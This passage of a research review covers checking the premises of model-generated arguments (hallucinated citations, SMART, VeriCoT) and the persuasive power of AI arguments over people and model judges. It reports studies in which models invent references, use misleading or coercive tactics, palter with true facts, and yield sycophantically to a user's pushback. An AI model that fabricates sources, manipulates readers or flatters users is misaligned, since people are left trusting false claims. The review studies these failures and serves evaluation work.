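A model may cite a reference that doesn't exist, so a premise with a reference isn't necessarily easier to check. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without web search. In 55.4% of the 24,518 responses, the title matched no paper in four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was itself made up, so a suitable paper may not always have existed.

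Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a similar spread among 13 models, from 14% to 95% invalid citations, and online search had no consistent effect on the rate.

Whether a premise's source exists doesn't determine whether the premise is true. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models wrote judgments for a Polish legal examination. Some cited statutes that don't exist, and others applied real provisions to unrelated points. The jury at first thought the judgments were legally valid. A checker therefore has to read the source and compare it with the premise, which Topaz and colleagues did not attempt for the real papers in their study.

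### How SMART checks a list

In *SMART*, Vallurupalli and Ferraro (2026) tested what happens when a program checks every premise before the model gives its verdict. They used 577 scientific claims, 183 about materials science and 394 about biomedicine.

One of the claims, "Genetic deletion of JAM-A decreases gut permeability," is false. JAM-A is a protein in the lining of the gut. When Qwen3 8B reasoned step by step, it called the claim supported and referred vaguely to "studies."

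SMART first has the model name up to five things in the claim whose state can change, such as JAM-A and gut permeability. It then prompts the model to act as an expert on each one. The experts take turns writing pairs of opposed premises until there are ten pairs, and each expert can see the earlier pairs. In one pair, the first premise is that JAM-A promotes the formation of tight junctions, which seal the gaps between cells in the gut lining, and the second is that JAM-A inhibits their formation.

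Next, the model receives one premise at a time, without the claim, and classifies it as true or false. In this example, it classifies the premise that JAM-A inhibits tight junctions as false. In a second version of SMART, the program searches the web for each premise and gives the model text from the top three results.

In the stance check, the model compares the premise with the claim, labels the premise as supporting, opposing or unsure, and rates its confidence in the label. If both premises in a pair survive, the program keeps the one with the higher rating. A judge model then reads the remaining premises in two groups, for and against, and gives the verdict. In this case it concludes that deleting JAM-A makes the gut more permeable, so the claim is refuted. If no premise survives, the program asks the model about the claim directly.

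The stance check is easy to get wrong. Even Vallurupalli and Ferraro write that the premise about promoting tight junctions supports the claim. It actually counts against the claim, because if JAM-A helps to seal the gut, removing it should make the gut leakier. A true premise can therefore end up in the wrong group, although the judge can still detect the mistake because it reads the premise as well as the heading.

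Some premises only restate the claim. Llama 3.1 8B wrote that "JAM-A deletion leads to a significant decrease in gut permeability", although the prompt forbade paraphrases. Checking that premise amounts to asking the model for its verdict on the claim again.

### What the checks added

Vallurupalli and Ferraro measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on refuted ones. They report that checking improved it by 2% to 7% on average, depending on the method. Their tables show that these are percentage points. Averaging the published scores of seven models gives the following gains over SMART without a truth check:

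| Method | Materials science | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| The model checks its own premises | 1.8 points | 2.0 points |
| The model checks them against web results | 2.6 points | 1.4 points |
| The model uses checked premises from a better generator | 5.3 points | 8.4 points |

The last row differs in who wrote the premises as well as who checked them. Checking alone added about two points, so much of the 7-point gain probably comes from better premises.

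The smaller model sometimes generated better premises. On the biomedical claims, Qwen3 32B scored 73.1% with its own premises and 87.3% with those of Qwen3 8B, which is a quarter of its size. GPT-5.4 mini also improved with the 8B model's premises, from 79.8% to 86.6%. Vallurupalli and Ferraro describe those premises as easy to check because each makes a single assertion. The 32B model's premises were more nuanced and harder to check, and too many of them supported the claim. These results are some of the best evidence for limiting each premise to one assertion.

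Checking premises by web search beat checking them against the model's own knowledge in only eight of 14 comparisons, and the changes ranged from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 6.8. The largest gain was for Llama 3.1 70B on materials science, where the web check left no premises for 63% of the claims, while the model's own check always left some. When no premises were left, the program asked the model for a verdict directly. The gain may therefore show that this model did better without its premises.

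None of this measures how many of the selected premises were true. Vallurupalli and Ferraro compared the biomedical premises with the research abstracts on which the correct labels were based, and the abstracts supported only 28% to 59% of them, depending on the model. The rest were not necessarily false, since a true premise may not appear in a particular abstract. The measure is also hard to interpret because GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest share of supported premises but nearly the highest accuracy. Vallurupalli and Ferraro prefer to infer the quality of the premises from the accuracy of the verdicts. This is risky because the judge is also prompted to use its own scientific knowledge, so it could reach the right verdict despite bad premises.

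### The same model, another model or documents

A model should check its own premises in a separate request, because it may otherwise let pass errors that it could detect if told to look for them. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, planted errors in mathematics problems and partial solutions. GPT-4.1 pointed out the error 28.2% of the time when asked only to answer, and 73.2% when told to check for errors. For o4-mini, a reasoning model, the figures were 4.0% and 74.2%.

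The request to check a premise should also leave out the argument. Wei and colleagues asked their prosecutor models whether invented claims were true. The models accepted more of these claims when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately. Training the models to persuade made them worse at spotting invented claims in both settings. Further training made them almost perfect at spotting them, but they kept using about as many misleading and coercive tactics as before.

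Even a separate check may miss false premises. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) found that models were generally better at confirming true claims than at rejecting false ones.

Checking premises with another model helps only where the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an overlap of 87%. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models was right less often than the best single model (84.3% against 90.5%), although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Oracle's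 Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77.

These figures are much higher than the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found between two models' self-consistent errors, partly because multiple-choice questions offer few ways to be wrong. The 60% also covers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues included cases in which the second model was right or inconsistent. Writing premises is more like answering open questions, but a checker that labels them true or false has only one way to be wrong. If the checker shares the misconception of the model that wrote a false premise, it will approve that premise.

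Documents can supply facts that neither model knows. The search-based checker that Hackenburg and colleagues used agreed well with professionals, while SMART's web check helped very little. This may be because SMART used only the text returned with three results and did not open the pages. The subject may also matter, because political claims get far more public discussion than the behaviour of one gut protein. A search should work well for a premise about carrots.

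### Calling a claim refuted for lack of support

Vallurupalli and Ferraro noticed that models often called a claim refuted only for lack of support. A lack of support is a reason to be uncertain, but the prompts had no option for uncertainty. The model was told to answer "Y" if the claim was supported and "N" if it was not, which encourages the mistake.

To correct for this, GPT-5.6 Sol read the models' explanations for the claims that really were refuted. If an explanation relied on missing support, the answer became "unknown" and no longer counted as correct. The paper reports that this affected 23% to 78% of the biomedical explanations with chain of thought and 11% to 46% with SMART, leaving aside one model with many failed replies. Those shares fit poorly with the changes in accuracy, which are the safer guide. The scores here are for the version of SMART in which the model checks its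 own premises:

| Claims and model | Chain of thought, before and after the filter | SMART, before and after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Materials science, Qwen3 8B | 61.0% → 36.9% | 56.8% → 43.5% |
| Materials science, GPT-5.4 mini | 71.3% → 60.0% | 75.0% → 70.2% |
| Biomedical, Qwen3 8B | 70.7% → 54.8% | 72.2% → 64.1% |
| Biomedical, GPT-5.4 mini | 82.6% → 75.0% | 79.8% → 76.5% |

SMART beat chain of thought in seven of 14 combinations of model and claim set before the filter, and in all 14 after it. Opposed pairs also beat single premises only with the filter, scoring about three points higher with it and about half a point lower without it. Pairs seem to have given the models better reasons for refuting claims without making more of their verdicts correct.

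Whether the filter is fair depends on what counts as a reason. One claim was that fluorine-containing additives let lithium-ion batteries run at up to 10 volts. Qwen3 8B with chain of thought correctly rejected it, with the explanation that such batteries typically run at 3.0 to 4.3 volts and that no widely accepted evidence supports 10. Vallurupalli and Ferraro list this as an unsupported refutation. But a claim of more than twice the usual voltage should have evidence, so the lack of any is a good reason for doubt. Vallurupalli and Ferraro acknowledge that the filter removes some sound answers. They have no similar filter for false claims that a model labels as supported based on incomplete knowledge, an error they describe as harder to filter.

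### Premises made to fit a step

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses premises to check a chain of thought instead of a claim. Its program, VeriCoT, translates each step into formal logic. A solver then determines whether the step follows from the statements accepted so far, contradicts them or does neither. If the step does neither, a language model looks for premises that would make it follow, which can come from the question, a document or common sense.

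In VeriCoT's example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The reasoning gives his birth year as 2005 and then his age as at most 18. The age doesn't follow until VeriCoT adds a missing premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. That premise would not be enough to support "at most 15". A later step relies on a rule about children who live with a parent, and VeriCoT finds the premise for it in the document. The solver rejects any premise that contradicts what it has already accepted, and a step that still lacks sufficient premises counts as ungrounded.

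Almost any step, even a false one, can be made to follow by adding some premise. Searching for such a premise is a small-scale version of verdict-first prompting, because the step is chosen before the premise. Let F stand for everything accepted so far and S for the next step. The premise "if F, then S" is always sufficient, and it is consistent with F unless S contradicts F. Suppose the reasoning goes from "carrots contain beta-carotene" to "carrots improve everyone's night vision". The premise "anything that contains beta-carotene improves everyone's night vision" closes the gap and passes the solver's checks.

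A premise's truth needs to be checked separately from its usefulness. Feng and colleagues make the same point with the premise that the sky is purple, which the solver could accept. They added a language model as a judge, which checks premises from a document against its text and decides whether common-sense premises are acceptable. In the judge's opinion, 87% to 96% of the document premises were grounded and 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises were acceptable across three sets of questions. Even if each premise has a 90% chance of being acceptable, the chance that five independent premises are all acceptable is only 59%.

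How much a pass is worth varies with the material. The last column here follows from the published rates:

| Questions | Chains of thought that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among those that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |
| Biomedical | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |

A pass is strong evidence about the answer in the logic puzzles, where the text supplies the facts and rules, but it provides very little evidence for biomedical questions, which are the closest to checking a claim about the world.

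### A true list and a fair list

The checks described so far examine only listed premises, so they can miss an important fact that was left out, as happened with the battery claim. With SMART, Qwen3 8B changed its correct verdict to "supported", on the grounds that fluorine additives increase voltage capacity and make batteries more stable at high voltages. Neither point supports a figure as high as 10 volts. Its explanation omitted the decisive fact, the normal range of 3.0 to 4.3 volts, which the same model had mentioned in its chain of thought.

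Asking for both sides doesn't guarantee a fair list either, because the later selection step can remove one side. GPT-5.4 mini wrote ten pairs of opposing premises for the false claim that the protein CENP-B inhibits heterochromatin, a tightly packed form of DNA. Selection kept four premises, all against the claim. Three of them don't mention CENP-B and only describe the part of the chromosome where it is found. The verdict was right, but the final list doesn't show that the model had also written premises for the claim.

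A list of true premises can also be deliberately misleading, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. When they told GPT-4o to argue truthfully for a conspiracy theory, it could still pick suggestive facts, leave out context and arrange true statements to imply something false. True premises can also mislead by accident, as with the factual premises behind some of the wrong answers in the maieutic experiment.

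Professional fact-checkers label such statements "half true". On the scale described in *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), the label covers statements that are partly accurate but omit important details or take things out of context. That project's collection contains 3,591 half-true statements and 2,454 true ones. Checking an argument's logic doesn't detect the omission. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, accepts that a sound argument can mislead when readers infer more than the premises support, and treats this as a limit of those methods.

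*Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) tries to detect selective evidence automatically by comparing the pieces of evidence for a claim two at a time. It flags possible cherry-picking when two pieces describe the same relationship but the things related in one are dissimilar or opposite to those in the other. This can reveal an inconsistency within a list of premises, but it can't find a fact missing from the list. Suppose a list says that carrots cause an improvement in the night vision of people who lack vitamin A and cause no change in the night vision of other people. The rule could flag that list as cherry-picked, but it would pass a list with only the first premise.

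## Whether generated arguments persuade people and models when they are false

A false premise or a lopsided list does little harm if readers notice the problem. Whether they notice it is separate from whether the argument persuades them. An argument is persuasive if it changes what a reader believes, even if the new belief is false.

Reasons can make readers accept more of a model's verdicts without helping them judge more claims correctly. To be useful, reasons have to raise acceptance of right verdicts by more than acceptance of wrong ones. Suppose a model is right about 50 of 100 claims, and readers accept 60% of its verdicts, whether right or wrong. They accept 30 right verdicts and reject 20 wrong ones, so they judge 50 claims correctly. If adding reasons raises acceptance to 80% in both groups, they accept 40 right verdicts and reject 10 wrong ones, so they still judge 50 claims correctly.

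### Reasons for any answer

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested how two-sided prompting affects readers. They took 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and kept the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer to each. They then had GPT-4o write a reason for and a reason against each answer, in at most two sentences. The researchers instructed it to favour the assigned side "no matter what" and to be as creative as necessary.

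One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. The reason against this answer was that people in many households share bedrooms. Like most of the reasons, it described a circumstance that would make the answer less likely but added no evidence about the case.

People and 17 language models rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each answer in each condition, and the ratings without reasons came from an earlier study. The table gives the change in the average rating, averaged over the two collections of questions.

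| Who rated | Which answer | Reason for it | Reason against it | Both reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Correct | −0.35 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| People | Wrong | +0.46 | −0.47 | −0.06 |
| OpenAI models | Correct | +0.26 | −1.72 | −0.57 |
| OpenAI models | Wrong | +0.96 | −0.75 | +0.21 |
| Other models | Correct | +0.37 | −1.15 | −0.34 |
| Other models | Wrong | +0.87 | −0.46 | +0.26 |

A reason for a wrong answer made both people and models judge that answer more plausible, and the effect was about twice as large for models. The OpenAI models also reacted most strongly to reasons against an answer. Palta and colleagues suspect these models favoured the reasons because GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, wrote them.

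Oddly, giving people a reason for a correct answer lowered their ratings of it. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious fact is "plausible", listeners conclude that it is only plausible. The rating scale may have strengthened this effect, because a score of 3 meant "plausible" and correct answers averaged above 4 when people saw no reasons.

Reading both reasons also brought the ratings of the two answers closer together. People rated the correct answers about 1.9 points above the wrong ones without reasons, and 1.2 points above them with both reasons. The gap fell from 1.9 to 1.1 for the OpenAI models and from 1.2 to 0.6 for the others. In one question, a police officer has just pulled over a speeding driver, and the wrong answer is that the officer will want to run away. People rated this answer 0.8 points higher after reading a reason for it and a reason against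 it. Two equal lists can create this false balance, and here it affected questions that people could already answer well by themselves.

These ratings measure plausibility, not truth. Someone who rates an unlikely answer higher after reading about a possible circumstance has not necessarily made a mistake. To test whether arguments mislead people, researchers need claims that are definitely true or false.

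### Explanations of a wrong verdict

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, used 200 claims that other people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. Half were true. Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims. One group read ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation. Another read an explanation of why the claim was true beside an explanation of why it was false, but did not see ChatGPT's verdict. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the explanations with ten Wikipedia passages in the prompt.

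The figures show how often people judged the claims correctly, split by whether the model's own verdict was right.

| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The verdict and an explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The verdict, an explanation and the passages | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |

When the model was wrong about a claim, people who read its explanation were less accurate than people who had no help, and less accurate than chance. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT. Showing people explanations for both answers instead of one raised accuracy on these claims from 35% to 56%, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the claims the model had judged correctly.

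Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If p is the share of claims it gets right, people's accuracy is:

With one explanation: 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

With both explanations: 0.73p + 0.56(1 − p)

The two are equal when p is 0.6. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly, so showing one explanation gave higher overall accuracy, roughly 76% against 69% for showing both sides. By this calculation, showing both sides improves average accuracy only on claims where the model is right less than 60% of the time. It may still be better when accepting a false claim would do more damage than rejecting a true one.

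People who judged correctly after reading both explanations usually said that one was more convincing or that the other contained mistakes. Some noticed that both explanations supported the same answer. For example, when ChatGPT was asked to explain why the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons was false, it objected that Neptune has 14. A better model would presumably avoid such mistakes when arguing the wrong side, so readers would lose this clue.

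Even GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes wrote opposing explanations that a reader who didn't know the answer had no way to choose between. For example, one false claim said that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. One explanation repeated that he ranked third, the other said that he ranked fifth, and both cited Wikipedia.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran a similar comparison with DeepSeek-R1 in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. The questions came from an Indian entrance exam for engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an argument about physics but seldom solve the problem. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. The middle column was calculated from the published rates.

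| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 47% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76.0% | 45% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 48% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 75.0% | 42% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 53% | 60.4% |

Showing people an argument for an answer made them accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Arguments for and against the answer were the only format that clearly raised both acceptance of right answers and rejection of wrong ones. But showing the full reasoning led to the same overall accuracy as this two-sided format, which beat the one-sided format by only about four judgments out of roughly 200 per group. Even the two-sided format's lead over showing nothing could be chance. Palod and colleagues' conclusion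 that no other format really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones is therefore too strong.

This pattern agrees with the earlier experiment. With these rates, the two formats do equally well when the model is right 61% of the time, almost the same figure as before. Palod and colleagues set the model's accuracy at 50%, which favoured the two-sided format. If the model had been right 90% of the time, the same explanations would have made the one-sided format look better.

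### When reasons helped people find errors

One-sided explanations can help people catch an AI's mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right, and recovered from its error 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With an explanation written by a language model, these rates rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Explanations by human experts raised them less, to 68.3% and 36.2%.

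The published rates imply that the AI was right 60% of the time, so someone who always followed it would have scored 60%. The group with the model's explanations scored 72.5%. The other groups scored between 47.0% and 55.5%, so they would have done better by always following the AI.

The kind of question probably explains much of the difference from the Wikipedia claims. An LSAT question normally contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Someone who reads that "carrots contain a pigment that amplifies light inside the eye" has no such text to check. Even on the LSAT, people with the best explanations missed more than half of the AI's errors.

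Showing the evidence beside a premise could help readers check the premise. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people looked at an AI system's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they decided whether to use the verdict or do more research, and could open two evidence documents in the same window. People overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the verdict was right.

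People used the evidence in the documents less often when they also had an explanation, though they went back to it when the explanation seemed poor. The more they trusted the system, the more they relied on its explanations rather than on the evidence. People who trust the system may therefore be more likely to accept a wrong explanation without checking it.

Convenience also affects whether people check the evidence. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which people opened at least one linked source only 22% to 28% of the time. Putting the passages on the same screen may not be enough, though. When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, adding the Wikipedia passages to its explanation raised people's accuracy from 35% to 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who read the passages without any explanation reached 54%. It may be safest to show people the evidence before the model's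 verdict, but neither experiment tested this.

Si and colleagues point out that two opposed explanations side by side amount to a debate with one turn each. In their results, this helps on the claims the model gets wrong. But Palta and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Parrish and colleagues whose title reports that single-turn debate does not help people with hard reading-comprehension questions. A longer debate would let each side answer the other. In the Torre example, the side that had the ranking right could quote the line from Wikipedia, so readers would not have to choose between two bare assertions.

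### More claims, more persuasion

A long list of premises may persuade people simply because it is long. The evidence for this comes from a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which measured how persuasive and how accurate AI models were in political conversations. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, talked with a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again.

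Supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Most of these effects come from conversations, and a list of premises is closer to a single written message. A 200-word message moved people about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation with the same model.

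Methods that made the models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. A newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In another test, a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and cut their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

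The false claims may not be what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use invented information, and it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that people respond to the amount of information, and models make more mistakes when they have to produce more of it. One kind of training raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without making the models less persuasive.

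The 2025 experiments checked the models' claims but not whether people noticed the false ones. A later study did look at this. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, mainly compared AI models with human persuaders. People discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI moved them further than any group of humans did:

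| Human persuaders | The AI's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary crowdworkers | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |

The AI's lead disappeared when it had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Its replies shrank from about 294 words to 55, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people changed their views. Counting only the accurate claims predicted this less well, accounting for 75%.

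After each conversation, people rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between this rating and the share of inaccurate claims was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot when the claims were inaccurate as when they were accurate.

The question about lying covered a whole conversation, so some people may have noticed a false claim and taken it for an honest mistake. Nobody set how accurate the AI would be in each of these conversations, so other differences between them could also have hidden an effect. Even so, a correlation of 0.05 gives no reason to expect readers to filter out false premises themselves.

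The two political studies are weaker evidence on whether people end up with false beliefs, because changing one's mind about a policy is not a factual error, whereas GPT-4o moved people towards conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

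The link between the number of claims and persuasion gives prompt writers another reason to ask for few premises, since a longer list may be less accurate but more persuasive.

### Models as judges of other models' arguments

Many of the systems in this field have a model read the premises and decide. A study of legal judgments suggests that length sways many models less than it sways people. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Another model then read the facts and one argument from each side and chose the winner. The study tested 20 model judges, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

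Each advocate argued each side equally often on average, so each would win about half the time if the judge decided only on the merits of the case. Instead, the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge, and the strongest won up to 90% of the time against the weakest.

The number of arguments had a small effect, and its direction varied. The side with more arguments won between 43% and 59% of the time. Only eight of the 20 judges had a clear preference. Five, including all four versions of Qwen3, favoured the longer list, while Gemini 3 Pro and one version of GPT-5.1 favoured the shorter one.

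These figures are less reliable than they look, because people find it hard to say where one argument ends and the next begins. Two research assistants counted the arguments in 50 texts and agreed on the number for only one. Suttle and Lillis then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 count the arguments in all the texts. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the fewest arguments, about 3.5 per text, so a Gemini judge that favored its own style would appear to prefer short lists. The advocate that wrote the most averaged only 4.3, so the range was far smaller than the 12 to 37 claims in the conversations with people. The models might well respond to a difference as large as the one in those conversations.

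The order of the arguments mattered more. When Suttle and Lillis swapped which side came first in the trials between the strongest and weakest advocates, the winner changed in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58% for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning. Anyone who uses a model to weigh two lists should run it in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie.

A one-sided argument can sway a model much more than two opposing ones. In another test, the judges first decided a case without arguments and then, in a separate prompt, received only an argument for the side they had rejected. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 7% of cases and Qwen3 32B in 93%, both with extended reasoning. When the prompt also included the judge's first verdict and presented the argument as a user's reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of changed verdicts rose from 11% to 55%. Suttle and Lillis blame sycophancy,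 the tendency to agree with the user, and think that giving arguments from both sides largely prevents it because there is no single user's opinion to agree with.

Competent judges had disagreed about these cases, so nobody can say which verdicts were right or whether the stronger advocates led the models towards better ones. Comparing the models with people doesn't settle this either. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the better one in only 100. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the models did, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the models consistently found it the least persuasive. In the experiments with *ART*, on claims that do have right answers, a strong judge did better when asked directly than when it judged a weaker model's arguments.

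### Training a model on the arguments it prefers

If models could recognise good arguments, they might learn to make better judgments by practising on their own. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried this with moral questions and a small version of Google's Gemma 4. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to confirm that nobody could fulfil both duties in any of them. The model wrote eight arguments at a time about what to do. It then compared every pair in both orders, and training rewarded the arguments it preferred.

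Before training, the model was a reasonable judge of arguments. When it gave the same answer with the arguments in either order, it agreed with human ratings 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% of the time when the human preference was strongest. But the reward did not depend on whether a moral judgment was sound.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that changed with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
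| Indirect, hedged replies to requests for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Siding with whoever tells the story, from either side of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picking the right moral of a fable out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model became more decisive. It used "must" and "should" far more often and gave fewer reasons introduced by "because". Its verdicts depended less on the order of the options, which users would probably take as a sign of sound judgment. But it was as likely as before to side with whoever told the story, became slightly more likely to accept the user's framing, and did worse on the fables, the only test with clear right answers.

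Training also made the model less reliable as a judge of arguments. On 47.3% of pairs, up from 33.5%, it either called a tie or changed its preference when the order of the arguments changed. When it chose consistently, it agreed with people as often as before.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues got much the same decisiveness without training by putting four carefully chosen examples in the prompt. The original model then changed its verdict with the order of the options only 2.1% of the time and sided with the storyteller less often, in 26.8% of cases. But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases, nearly six times as often as before. A premise prompt with worked examples could have a similar side effect, so its designers should test it on misleading claims as well as reordered ones.
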